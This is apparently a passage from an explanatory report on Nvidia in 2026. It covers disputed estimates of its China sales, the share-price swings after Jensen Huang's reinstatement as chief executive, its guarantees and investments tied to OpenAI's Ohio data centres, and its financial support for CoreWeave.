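US export controls stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese customers. It can sell them limited numbers of the H200, a chip from its older Hopper generation, under licences that took more than six months to obtain. China's importance to Nvidia is disputed, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to more than a fifth of its main business.

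The high estimate comes from Culper Research (2026), a small firm that published a report on Nvidia on 13 May. Culper believes China still accounted for over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January. Compute revenue comes from data-centre processors and excludes networking equipment and gaming chips. Dayen gives the figure as a share of total revenue, which overstates Culper's claim.

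Nvidia, by contrast, has said that Hopper shipments to China were under 1% of data-centre revenue in a recent quarter, according to Estrada (2026), in *A Short Seller Says China Drove "Over 20%" of Nvidia's Compute Sales*. If that was the quarter to July, when data centres brought in $89 billion, the shipments were worth less than $0.9 billion. Estrada points out that the two figures could both be true, because a chip sold to a buyer in Southeast Asia and later moved to China does not count as a sale to China. The 8% in Nvidia's filing does not settle the matter, since it depends on how the company assigns customers to countries.

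Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's shares, which gave it a reason to prefer the most damaging estimate it could defend. It discloses the bet on the first page of its argument ("We are short Nvidia"), and its terms of use warn that it may trade in the shares immediately after publishing, in either direction and whatever its report concludes. Some of its evidence comes from people it does not name. None of this means that its documents are false.

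Culper's best evidence concerns Megaspeed's finances. The company's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later, almost entirely because of $2.9 billion in deposits from an unnamed source. In June 2024 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its whole business as collateral to a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. Between December 2024 and January 2026 Speedmatrix imported products worth $4.6 billion, most of them from a server maker that is one-third owned by the Chinese state. Culper concludes that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed's purchases. Nvidia's assurance that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders is compatible with this, because a lender need not own shares.

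If the filings are as Culper describes them, they make Chinese financing quite likely, but they do not show where the chips ended up. A Chinese company could pay for servers in Malaysia and use them over the internet without moving them to China. Culper's 20% includes business through such intermediaries as well as illegal smuggling. Its allegation of smuggling at Megaspeed relies partly on one source, who described "dummy servers" in a data centre. By 21 November the US government had extended its restrictions to remote use, so the distinction between remote use and smuggling will matter less for future sales than for past ones.

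The $4.6 billion of imports is also only a small part of Culper's total. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion in a single quarter of fiscal 2026, so a fifth of the year's compute revenue would be tens of billions of dollars. Reaching that total would take many other buyers like Megaspeed, and Culper's evidence about them is thinner.

The share price doesn't show who is right. In mid-November, Hong (2026) reported in *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* that Culper's bet had paid off. But Nvidia set its record close almost five months after Culper published, and much of the fall since that close coincided with news about Huang, interest rates and AI spending. Estrada argues that other customers could take many of the chips, so even if Culper's estimate is correct, Nvidia would not necessarily lose a fifth of its compute sales if the trade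 stopped.

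## The reinstatement rally of 23 November and the trading since

Nvidia's shares rose 31% on Monday 23 November, the day the board announced Huang's return, and added more market value than any American company had ever gained in one session. By 4 December they had lost about two-thirds of the gain.

### The campaign for Huang's return

On 17 November, when the board ruled out having him back, Huang said he would be honoured to return if the directors judged it best. By Monday morning, an open letter called "Stand with Jensen" had more than 206,000 signatures, as Almazora reported in *Back by popular demand* (2026). More than 10,000 of the signers said they worked for Nvidia. The counts come from the letter's own website, so they are at best a rough guide to opinion inside the company. Elon Musk and the chief executives of Shopify and Epic Games also signed.

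Two shareholders, Altimeter Capital and Atreides Management, asked the board to keep Huang's return possible. In a letter on Friday 20 November, Methuselah Advisors, a New York advisory firm, accused the board of "an extraordinary failure of corporate stewardship" and asked whether the directors had put worries about personal conduct and reputation ahead of shareholders' money.

President Trump wrote on Sunday that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. On Monday he told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and convinced them. "I made the deal," he said, as quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*. He also said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026).

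The board acknowledged only "input from senior levels of the United States government". It did not mention the president, the investors or the open letter, so outsiders can't be sure what changed the directors' minds. The government's assurance was probably the most useful to them, because they were still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and the letter's signers couldn't tell them whether it was safe to have him back.

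### The terms of the reinstatement

The directors said they had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. Harvey Jones stayed on as chair, so Huang returned to a board with more independent leadership than the one he had left. The independent directors' investigation would continue to its conclusion, and Huang promised to cooperate with it.

NVIDIA also described two changes to its internal oversight. A new committee of independent directors, advised by specialist lawyers, would oversee export controls and national security risks. The company would also hire a chief compliance officer, who would report to a board committee and not only to Huang. It was just beginning its search for the officer.

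The board had reinstated Huang before finishing its own investigation. This became more awkward on 4 December, when Nvidia explained why its quarterly filing would be late. The company said its controls had a material weakness because senior managers had failed to set the right "tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as its policy required, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Less than two weeks after expressing confidence in Huang, the company was telling regulators that its leadership had broken its rules. The two positions were not contradictory, since the board could believe that Huang had been candid in November about things he should have reported earlier.

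### The trading of 23 November

Share prices seemed likely to rise that Monday even without the news of Huang's return. The Associated Press noted that futures, which are contracts on an index's later value, were already pointing to a gain when the news came out. Peck (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Nvidia was up nearly 29% before the market opened. About an hour into the session the shares had touched $171.50, according to *英伟达股价站上170美元/股* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). They closed at $165.05, up $39.52.

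That is a gain of 31.48% at the close, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The price comes from Hilotin's *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) gives lower figures, $164.50 and 31.05%, based on a quote from ten minutes after the close. The higher figures are better supported, because Reuters and the Associated Press also reported 31.5%. The 24/7 Wall St. page also puts the S&P 500 about 16 points above its official close, so its other "closing" prices may be slightly off.

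The 55-cent difference is worth about $13 billion across Nvidia's roughly 24.2 billion shares. A gain of $39.52 a share adds about $956 billion to the company's value, while the lower price gives a gain of about $943 billion. Kiplinger's figure is $954 billion, which implies slightly fewer shares. Huang owns about 3.5% of Nvidia, so his stake rose by around $33 billion.

The S&P 500 rose 4.73% to 7,237.17 and the Nasdaq Composite 6.51% to 24,089.56, their biggest one-day gains since April 2025. The S&P 500 recovered just over half of the previous week's loss. The rally ended the corrections in the S&P 500 and the Dow, but the Nasdaq Composite remained in one.

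The companies in the Nasdaq 100 added more than $2 trillion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia accounted for $954 billion of that, a little under half.

Some of the largest gains were at companies that build or rent out AI computing capacity. IREN, which runs data centres, rose 23.5%, CoreWeave 22.3% and the server maker Dell 20.9%. CoreWeave depends on Nvidia for chips and financial support, so investors had reason to see Huang's return as good news for it. Oracle's 12.3% rise is harder to attribute to his return because the company announced the same day that it had all the money it needed for its data-centre deal with OpenAI.

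Nvidia's direct competitors gained much less. AMD rose 6.85% and Broadcom 3.0%, although each had lost more than 10% on Friday. They had gained on 12 November, when investors saw Nvidia's troubles as an opportunity for its competitors, so it makes sense that they benefited less when those troubles ended. CrowdStrike fell 8.9% just after agreeing to buy another security company for about $44 billion, a deal unrelated to Huang.

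### Why a 31% rise did not undo a 24% fall

Nvidia closed at $166.19 on 12 November and $125.53 on 20 November, a fall of 24.5%. To get back to $166.19, the shares had to rise by $40.66, or 32.4%. This percentage is larger than the fall because it is measured from the lower price.

The 31.48% rise left the shares 0.7% below their 12 November close. By that close, investors had already been trading on the resignation for a full day, so measuring from it leaves out their first reaction. The last close before the announcement was $173.73, calculated from figures in Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). The shares had fallen 27.7% from that price before the rally, and would have had to rise 38.4% to return to it.

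| Starting close | Fall to 20 November | Rise needed to undo it | Shortfall on 23 November | Shortfall on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October, $239.24 (record) | 47.5% | 90.6% | 31.0% | 42.0% |
| 6 November, $186.64 (before Huang's apology) | 32.7% | 48.7% | 11.6% | 25.6% |
| 11 November, $173.73 (before the announcement) | 27.7% | 38.4% | 5.0% | 20.1% |
| 12 November, $166.19 (after the announcement) | 24.5% | 32.4% | 0.7% | 16.5% |

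Nvidia's high of $171.50 that day was still below its price on the eve of the announcement. Someone who bought at the record close needed the shares to nearly double from their 20 November price to break even, and was still down almost a third after the stock's best day in 23 years.

### How much of the gain was due to Huang

Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments thought the rally confirmed that Huang is "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade". David Miller of Catalyst Funds agreed that it showed how critical Huang was to investors' confidence. The size of the gain seems to support them. If Nvidia is worth a fraction *d* less without Huang, and his return is a complete surprise, the shares should rise by *d*/(1 − *d*). The 31.48% rise implies that *d* is about 24%. If investors had already given him a one-in-five chance of coming back, *d* would have to be about 30%. Ives's estimate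 before the resignation was 25% to 30%.

The earlier price moves, however, suggest that Huang's leadership had a much smaller effect on the share price. Nvidia fell only 4.3% on the day it announced that he had left, and 2.9% on the first day of trading after the board ruled out his return. Much of the 31% rise therefore probably had other causes. Investors may have first underestimated how much his absence would hurt Nvidia, but it is hard to see what they could have learned about his importance to the company between 18 and 23 November.

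Part of the rally was probably a rebound from Friday, when investors sold AI shares as a group. Other chipmakers also rose on Monday, with Micron up about 19% and Intel 16%. An index of chipmakers gained 14%, about 17 percentage points less than Nvidia. But Huang's return may have helped the other chipmakers too, in which case subtracting their gains from Nvidia's would remove part of the effect of his return.

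Investors also learned from the announcement that senior officials had cleared Huang on national security grounds and that the president was willing to intervene on Nvidia's behalf. According to a summary by 24/7 Wall St., guests on CNBC's *Halftime Report* debated whether this amounted to a "presidential put" on AI shares. A put lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls, so the phrase implies that Trump would step in to limit losses. If some investors bought for that reason, the rally reflected the value of Trump's support as well as Huang's return.

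Mark Hackett of Nationwide told Kiplinger that Nvidia had not been worth so much less on Friday and was not suddenly worth 30% more on Monday: "These are trillions of dollars moving on emotion, not fundamentals." He is surely right that the factories Nvidia uses, its customers and its chip designs were the same on both days. But a share price also depends on what could go wrong, and the risk of a long leadership crisis or a fight with Washington had changed over the weekend. Hackett's argument also doesn't show which of the two prices was wrong.

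Ben Preston, who manages a global share fund at Orbis, had warned before the reinstatement that it might not solve Nvidia's problems. One of the problems he had in mind was the company's use of its own balance sheet to fund sales.

### The shares since the return

| Date | Nvidia's closing price | Nvidia since the row above | S&P 500 close | S&P 500 since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | $125.53 | – | 6,910 | – |
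| 23 November | $165.05 | +31.5% | 7,237 | +4.7% |
| 25 November | about $149.30 | −9.5% | about 7,183 | −0.8% |
| 27 November | $150.49 | +0.8% | 7,298 | +1.6% |
| 3 December | about $150.57 | +0.1% | 7,406 | +1.5% |
| 4 December | about $138.81 | −7.8% | 7,297 | −1.5% |

The 27 November price comes from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Rise 19.88% From Nov. 20 Close Ahead of Senate Hearing* (2026), and the price for the 25th is calculated from the daily change reported there. The two December prices are calculated from an intraday quote in 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) and the percentage change at the close in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

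The rally lasted one day. Nvidia fell on Tuesday 24 November and was down more than 7% further early on Wednesday, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026). That morning Micron was down 9%, CoreWeave 10% and the S&P 500 2.8%, and Anthropic traded at about $79, below the $83 at which it had sold its shares six days before. The S&P 500 recovered most of its loss by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Over the two days Nvidia lost about $16 of its $39.52 gain.

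Nvidia rose 0.8% in Friday's shortened session after Thanksgiving, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3%. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) called the week Wall Street's best in more than a year. That week followed a much worse one, so the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

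On 1 December, Huang gave a closed-door interview to House committees, and Nvidia released new AI models and announced a partnership with the chipmaker Cerebras. Its shares rose 2.7% that day but fell again on the 2nd. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital, quoted in CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq* (2026), said investors had "basically decided to give Jensen a pass" but that lawmakers and regulators had not. At a public hearing on 3 December, senators of both parties attacked Huang over his affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. The shares closed that day within a few cents of their price on 27 November.

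Nvidia's steepest fall since Huang's return came on 4 December, when its shares lost 7.81% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Three days earlier, Colette Kress had told a conference that Nvidia was "well into completing" the document. The company had not missed such a deadline since 2006. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) described Nvidia as leading the day's losses.

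However, the filing is a poor explanation for most of the fall. AMD lost 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), and neither company had a late report or a chief executive under investigation. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target, which is bad news for every company that sells AI chips. The timing also fits the OpenAI report, because shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo before New York had opened, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

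Interest rates are an unlikely cause, because a weak jobs report had led traders to expect fewer rate rises in 2027. With an hour of trading left, more S&P 500 companies were up than down, even though the index had lost 1.5%. Investors were selling technology shares and keeping most of the rest.

### Whether stocks had reached their bottom

On the morning of Huang's return, Glen Smith of GDS Wealth Management wrote that "the bottom in stocks is likely in" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated*). So far he has been right. The S&P 500 did not close below its 20 November level in the following two weeks, and on 4 December it closed 5.6% above it. Nvidia was still 10.6% above its own low that day.

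Eight sessions are a short test, though, and Smith's forecast would probably have held that long even if he had no insight into the market. The S&P 500 had risen 4.73% by the close on 23 November, so it would have needed to lose 4.5% to reach a new low. The VIX, the index of expected market swings, stood at 26.62, which corresponds to typical daily moves of about 1.7%. If the S&P 500 had moved up and down at random by that much each day, it would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of avoiding a new closing low for eight sessions.

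Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said that day that the rebound had further to go and that it was not too late to buy technology shares again. The Nasdaq Composite has gained only 0.4% since then. On 1 December it closed about 40 points short of leaving its correction, according to Kiplinger, and then fell back. By 4 December, Nvidia's shares had fallen 15.9% from their 23 November close.

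That loss also weakens the reason Smith gave for his forecast. He thought the market had probably stopped falling because Huang's return removed a major source of uncertainty. If so, Nvidia should have kept its gain at least as well as other companies did, but it lost most of it while the S&P 500 kept all of its own. Company profits may better explain why the index held up. On the day of the rally, the Associated Press cited figures from the data firm FactSet showing that S&P 500 companies were on course to report earnings per share almost 33% higher than a year earlier.

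## Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and its guarantees

Nvidia has bought shares in OpenAI and promised to cover part of OpenAI's rent if OpenAI defaults. Most of the large sums in headlines about these deals come from plans that Nvidia never signed. By November 2026, Nvidia's biggest obligation on OpenAI's behalf was a guarantee of up to $105 billion, which takes effect in stages as data centres open in Ohio.

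### From a $100 billion plan to a $105 billion guarantee

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, which would use roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. A letter of intent describes a deal that two companies hope to make, and it is usually not binding. By February 2026 Huang was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). OpenAI's funding round that month included $30 billion from Nvidia.

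In late July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was discussing a much larger kind of support. Nvidia might provide a $250 billion backstop for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion of financing for the chips inside, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, would build the campus and lease it to OpenAI. OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a stronger company behind the lease. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia would have helped to arrange the chip financing without guaranteeing it.

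Fortune (2026) noted that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day after the report. At about $210 a share, the average price Nvidia paid to buy back its stock that quarter, the fall cut its market value by almost $230 billion, nearly as much as the whole proposed guarantee. Investors are very unlikely to have expected Nvidia to lose the full amount guaranteed, so if the report caused the fall, they were probably also worried that customers who needed this much help were not a reliable source of demand.

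On 14 August the *Journal* reported that Nvidia would at first back only half of the project, for less than $120 billion, to address investors' concerns. Dina concluded that the share price had forced the change, since nothing about the campus had changed in three weeks. The timing fits that explanation, but early figures in a negotiation often come down, and some people at Nvidia reportedly had doubts.

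Nvidia (2026) announced a signed deal on 17 August covering 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, with an option on another 3.75 gigawatts. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The guarantees are capped at $105 billion in total.

| Date | Arrangement | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent |
| February 2026 | Shares in OpenAI | $30 billion | Announced investment |
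| July 2026 | Guarantee for the Ohio campus | $250 billion | Reported talks |
| July 2026 | Financing for the campus's chips | Up to $350 billion | Reported talks |
| August 2026 | Guarantees for about half the campus | Up to $105 billion | Signed, payable only after a default |
| August 2026 | Shares in SB Energy | $1.5 billion | Announced investment |

The letter of intent and the two sets of July talks add up to $700 billion, but none of them obliged Nvidia to pay anything.

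Most of the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion came from Nvidia covering less of the site. The signed guarantees apply to 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts of computing equipment planned, or 53%. (The 10-gigawatt figure presumably includes power for cooling and other uses.) Applying that share to the $250 billion gives about $133 billion, so roughly $28 billion of the drop came from Nvidia promising less per gigawatt. If Nvidia took up its option on the same terms, its maximum exposure would rise to about $198 billion. The choice is entirely Nvidia's, so it makes sense to leave that sum out of its present obligations, but a larger guarantee remains possible.

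In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) valued its equity investments at $99 billion and said it had promised to invest a further $25 billion. Both totals include many companies besides OpenAI. The $99 billion also includes increases in the value of Nvidia's shareholdings, so it doesn't show how much cash Nvidia spent. Nvidia reported gains of $23.7 billion on these shareholdings in the first half of its financial year.

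### How an investment comes back as chip sales

A typical circular deal works like this:

1. Nvidia pays cash for shares in an AI company. It has exchanged one asset for another, so the payment does not reduce its profit.
2. The AI company adds money from other investors and lenders and signs a contract for computing capacity, often with a cloud company.
3. The cloud company uses the contract to borrow money, then orders Nvidia's systems.
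4. Nvidia delivers the systems and records the sale as revenue.
5. If the AI company grows, new investors may pay more for its shares. Nvidia can then report a gain on its stake as well as the profit on its chips.

Nvidia's gains on shares in other companies came to $7.8 billion in the quarter to July, about 11% of its profit before tax. Not all of this came from shares in its customers, because Nvidia also owns shares in companies such as Intel.

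Nvidia delivers real chips and receives real cash in such a deal, but its sales figures become a less reliable measure of demand. Rising sales normally show that customers are willing to spend their own money on a product. When the seller has provided some of the money, investors have to find out how much the customer would have bought without help.

Nvidia explains that many AI companies have plenty of demand but can't borrow cheaply enough to serve it. This is plausible for a young company with a long list of customers and no credit rating. Nvidia also has a strong reason of its own to help, because it will need customers who can pay for what it makes. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter.

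### An illustrative example

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer, which then buys $30 billion of chips at a gross margin of 75%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. The dollar figures are invented, but the margin is close to the 74.8% Nvidia reported for its latest quarter.

Nvidia records $30 billion of revenue. The chips cost $7.5 billion to make, so its gross profit is $22.5 billion. The customer paid the $30 billion with $10 billion from Nvidia and $20 billion it had to raise elsewhere. After paying for the shares and the chips, Nvidia has $12.5 billion more cash than it started with, and it still owns the shares.

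If the customer fails, Nvidia's loss depends mostly on whether the customer has already paid for the chips. The table leaves out tax and other running costs, and assumes the shares become worthless and Nvidia recovers none of the unpaid bills.

| | Customer survives | Customer fails after paying in full | Customer fails owing $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue first recorded | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
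| Gross profit first recorded | $22.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Loss on the shares | – | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss on unpaid bills | – | – | $20 billion |
| Profit after these losses | $22.5 billion | $12.5 billion | −$7.5 billion |
| Net cash | +$12.5 billion | +$12.5 billion | −$7.5 billion |

If the customer has paid, Nvidia loses its $10 billion stake but is still better off than if it had made neither the investment nor the sale. It needs only $7.5 billion of outside money to recover its cash, because the chips cost so little to make compared with their price. This helps explain why Nvidia is willing to finance its customers when a supplier with thin margins would not be.

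Nvidia does worse if the customer would have bought the chips anyway, because the investment then produced no extra sales and Nvidia has lost $10 billion. Even when the sales are extra, the customer's failure also ends its future orders, and its used chips may be resold in competition with Nvidia's new ones.

Nvidia would report the revenue when it delivered the chips, but might not report the losses until years later. Investors who valued the company on the early profits and expected them to grow could lose far more than the $10 billion.

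### How a guarantee differs

Nvidia pays no cash upfront when it gives a guarantee. The customer relies on Nvidia's credit to borrow or sign a lease, the developer uses the lease to raise money for construction, and Nvidia sells the chips that go into the finished building. Nvidia loses money on the guarantee only if the customer defaults.

The Ohio agreement covers "land, power and shell", the industry's term for the site, its electricity supply and the building without its computers. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares it to a guarantee behind a car lease that the car will be worth a set amount when the driver returns it. If OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and, if it can't find one, try to sell the property. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI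 must repay Nvidia.

For example, if the guarantee on one building were $12 billion and SB Energy could recover $9 billion of it from a buyer, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia the same amount, but Nvidia might not recover much of it because OpenAI would have just defaulted.

Nvidia describes its guarantees as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments", so Dina's claim that Nvidia is backing the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent is a little too simple. A data centre loses value mainly when nobody will pay the old rent for it, so guaranteeing its value largely means guaranteeing its rent.

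In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its hardware there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to Webull. At a gross margin of 75%, that is $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the $105 billion maximum Nvidia could owe under the guarantees. The profit would cover that liability only if OpenAI paid for a whole generation of equipment before defaulting. Nvidia would do much worse if OpenAI defaulted soon after the buildings opened.

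Huang denied that this is circular financing in a post on the day of the deal, writing "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," as The State of AI reported. If OpenAI does pay, he is right that Nvidia will not have funded the rent. But the deal fits the definition of circular financing whoever ends up paying, because SB Energy wanted a guarantee in case OpenAI did not pay, and Nvidia might not have made the sales without one.

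The ownership is circular too. Nvidia is now a shareholder in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, alongside SoftBank and OpenAI itself, and it also owns a stake in OpenAI.

A writer at Semafor likened this kind of deal to parents co-signing the lease on their child's first flat. Talking Points Memo was harsher, comparing it to an employee co-signing for an employer whose business makes no money but who pays the employee's salary. The second comparison captures the main danger, which bankers call wrong-way risk. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when the Ohio buildings would be hard to let and Nvidia's own profits would probably be falling.

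But it overstates how much Nvidia depends on OpenAI. In August Kress said that all the AI laboratories together would provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, according to Fortune (2026). The full $105 billion is also only about four months of Nvidia's operating income at the latest quarter's rate. And OpenAI could fail for reasons largely unrelated to demand, such as losing customers to Anthropic or Google. Another tenant might then quickly take over a site with buildings and a large power supply, though Google would be an awkward candidate because it has its own chips.

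Another chip company, Broadcom, had guaranteed a deal for Anthropic a few weeks before the July report, according to the same Semafor article.

### What the $118 billion covers

Nvidia reported $118 billion in guarantees in its results on 17 November, while Huang was gone. That was $9.5 billion more than in the previous quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio agreement accounts for $105 billion, or 89%, of the total. The other $13 billion or so covers smaller arrangements, including guarantees of cloud companies' leases, which stood at $3.5 billion in July.

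This total excludes the $250 billion figure, which came from negotiations over the whole Ohio campus. The $105 billion agreement replaced that figure, so adding the two would count the same project twice.

The $118 billion is the most that Nvidia could have to pay if every covered partner defaulted and nobody recovered anything. Very little of the Ohio portion could have fallen due in November 2026, if any. The terms in Nvidia's July-quarter report, which it filed while Huang was still in charge, limit it in several ways:

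- Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that part of the site begins. SB Energy must first make the building ready for use.
- There are nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to open in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.
- The amount at risk rises as each phase opens and falls as OpenAI pays its rent over 20 years.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

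Nvidia may never have the full $105 billion at risk at once, because the early phases will start to shrink before the later ones open. If OpenAI collapsed in 2027, Nvidia would probably owe nothing on the Ohio leases, but it would still lose its investment in OpenAI and the sales it had expected.

The total can also make Nvidia's commitments look too small. It excludes $36 billion of agreements to rent computing capacity from cloud companies if other customers don't use it, and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia has signed and expects to pass on to others. Both figures are from July. These commitments would also cost Nvidia more if demand for AI fell, though they are not guarantees in the accounting sense.

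Kress told analysts in November that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) presented these conditions as previously undisclosed, which is only partly right because Nvidia had already disclosed in the earlier filing that the guarantees would not start until the leases did. Kress called her statement a clarification and said the policy had not changed.

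The clarification probably mattered most to lenders. A guarantee that starts when a building is finished does not protect them during construction, when delays and rising costs are most likely to cause trouble, so someone other than the guarantor has to bear that risk.

### Kress's doubts and Huang's return

Kress had reportedly opposed some of these deals in private. A Reuters article published by Tuoi Tre News, *Colette Kress, the CFO who challenged Huang's bets, is Nvidia's interim CEO* (2026), cited two people who described her as a counterweight to Huang. One said she and her staff had clashed with him and the sales team over large financing deals, including investments in OpenAI and the cloud company Lambda. The Information's *Interim Nvidia CEO Colette Kress Has Tried to Tame Nvidia’s Riskiest Bets* gave a similar account.

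It is less clear that she was responsible for cutting the Ohio guarantee. Technopolis News wrote that she reportedly was, but the Reuters article only mentioned the cut after describing the clashes. Reuters also gave the lower figure as $120 billion, while Nvidia signed for $105 billion. The *Journal* had attributed the change to investors' concerns. Both accounts could be true, because a finance chief has a much stronger case for a smaller deal after the shares have fallen. The stories about her caution also came out just as she took over a company whose investors wanted reassurance, so people close to her had a reason to share those stories.

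Kress defended the deals in public. She signed the filing that disclosed the Ohio guarantees, and nine days later she said of Nvidia's investments in its partners that "our risk is limited". She could consistently have thought that $250 billion was too much and that $105 billion, with a cap and a long list of conditions, was acceptable.

During her short time in charge, Kress changed Nvidia's tone on financing more than its terms. She told analysts that the company was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance, but insisted that it was not withdrawing from such deals. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relays a *Journal* report that investors and customers could expect Kress to rein in the financing, but that Huang had already begun to pull back before he left. By then Nvidia had supported a record 129 venture deals.

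Huang's return on 23 November did not alter the signed contracts, which bind Nvidia whoever runs it. None of the board's changes to oversight dealt with lending to customers. As finance chief again, Kress could argue against a deal but could no longer make the final decision. A venture capitalist had told Reuters that only Huang was likely to invest so aggressively in Nvidia's customers. Two weeks were too short to tell whether he had become more selective. A better test will be whether Nvidia uses its option to guarantee the rest of the Ohio site.

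## Nvidia's support for CoreWeave and other companies that rent out its chips

Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI are by far its largest, but it also supports several *neoclouds*, companies that mainly rent out AI chips in data centres. CoreWeave is the biggest. When Huang resigned, some investors thought the neoclouds had the most to lose, and the economist Dean Baker wrote that Nvidia had been subsidising the buyers of most of its chips. Nvidia's sales figures do not support Baker's claim as he put it, though a narrower version may be right.

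### Borrowing to buy chips

A neocloud borrows money, buys thousands of Nvidia's chips, installs them in data centres and rents the computing power to AI developers and other businesses. It competes with the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The hyperscalers can pay for chips with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. A neocloud has no such profits, so it needs lenders who believe the rent will cover the debt.

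CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it still lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest cost it $846 million, or 23% of revenue. Without the interest, and ignoring tax, it would have made $137 million. CoreWeave also plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion this year on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. This is nearly three times the revenue it expects, and it has to raise most of the difference from outside the company.

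CoreWeave does not seem to be short of customers. In August its chief executive said that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*), and its backlog of signed contracts has since grown from $104 billion to about $132.5 billion. Even so, one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business" after the latest results (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt, which is borrowing without specific assets as collateral, for now. It therefore depends more on loans against its chips and contracts, where Nvidia's support is most useful.

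Jacobides (2026) argued in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* that the AI boom depends less on who runs Nvidia than on who keeps the gains. Nvidia currently keeps far more of them than CoreWeave. Its operating income was 67% of revenue last quarter, while CoreWeave, its largest neocloud customer, made a loss.

### What Nvidia provides

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns shares in it and has promised to rent its unsold capacity. *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*, by the research firm Sacra, describes a $2 billion share purchase. The rental promise dates from September 2025, has an initial value of $6.3 billion and lasts until 13 April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. CoreWeave must first sell what it can to its own customers.

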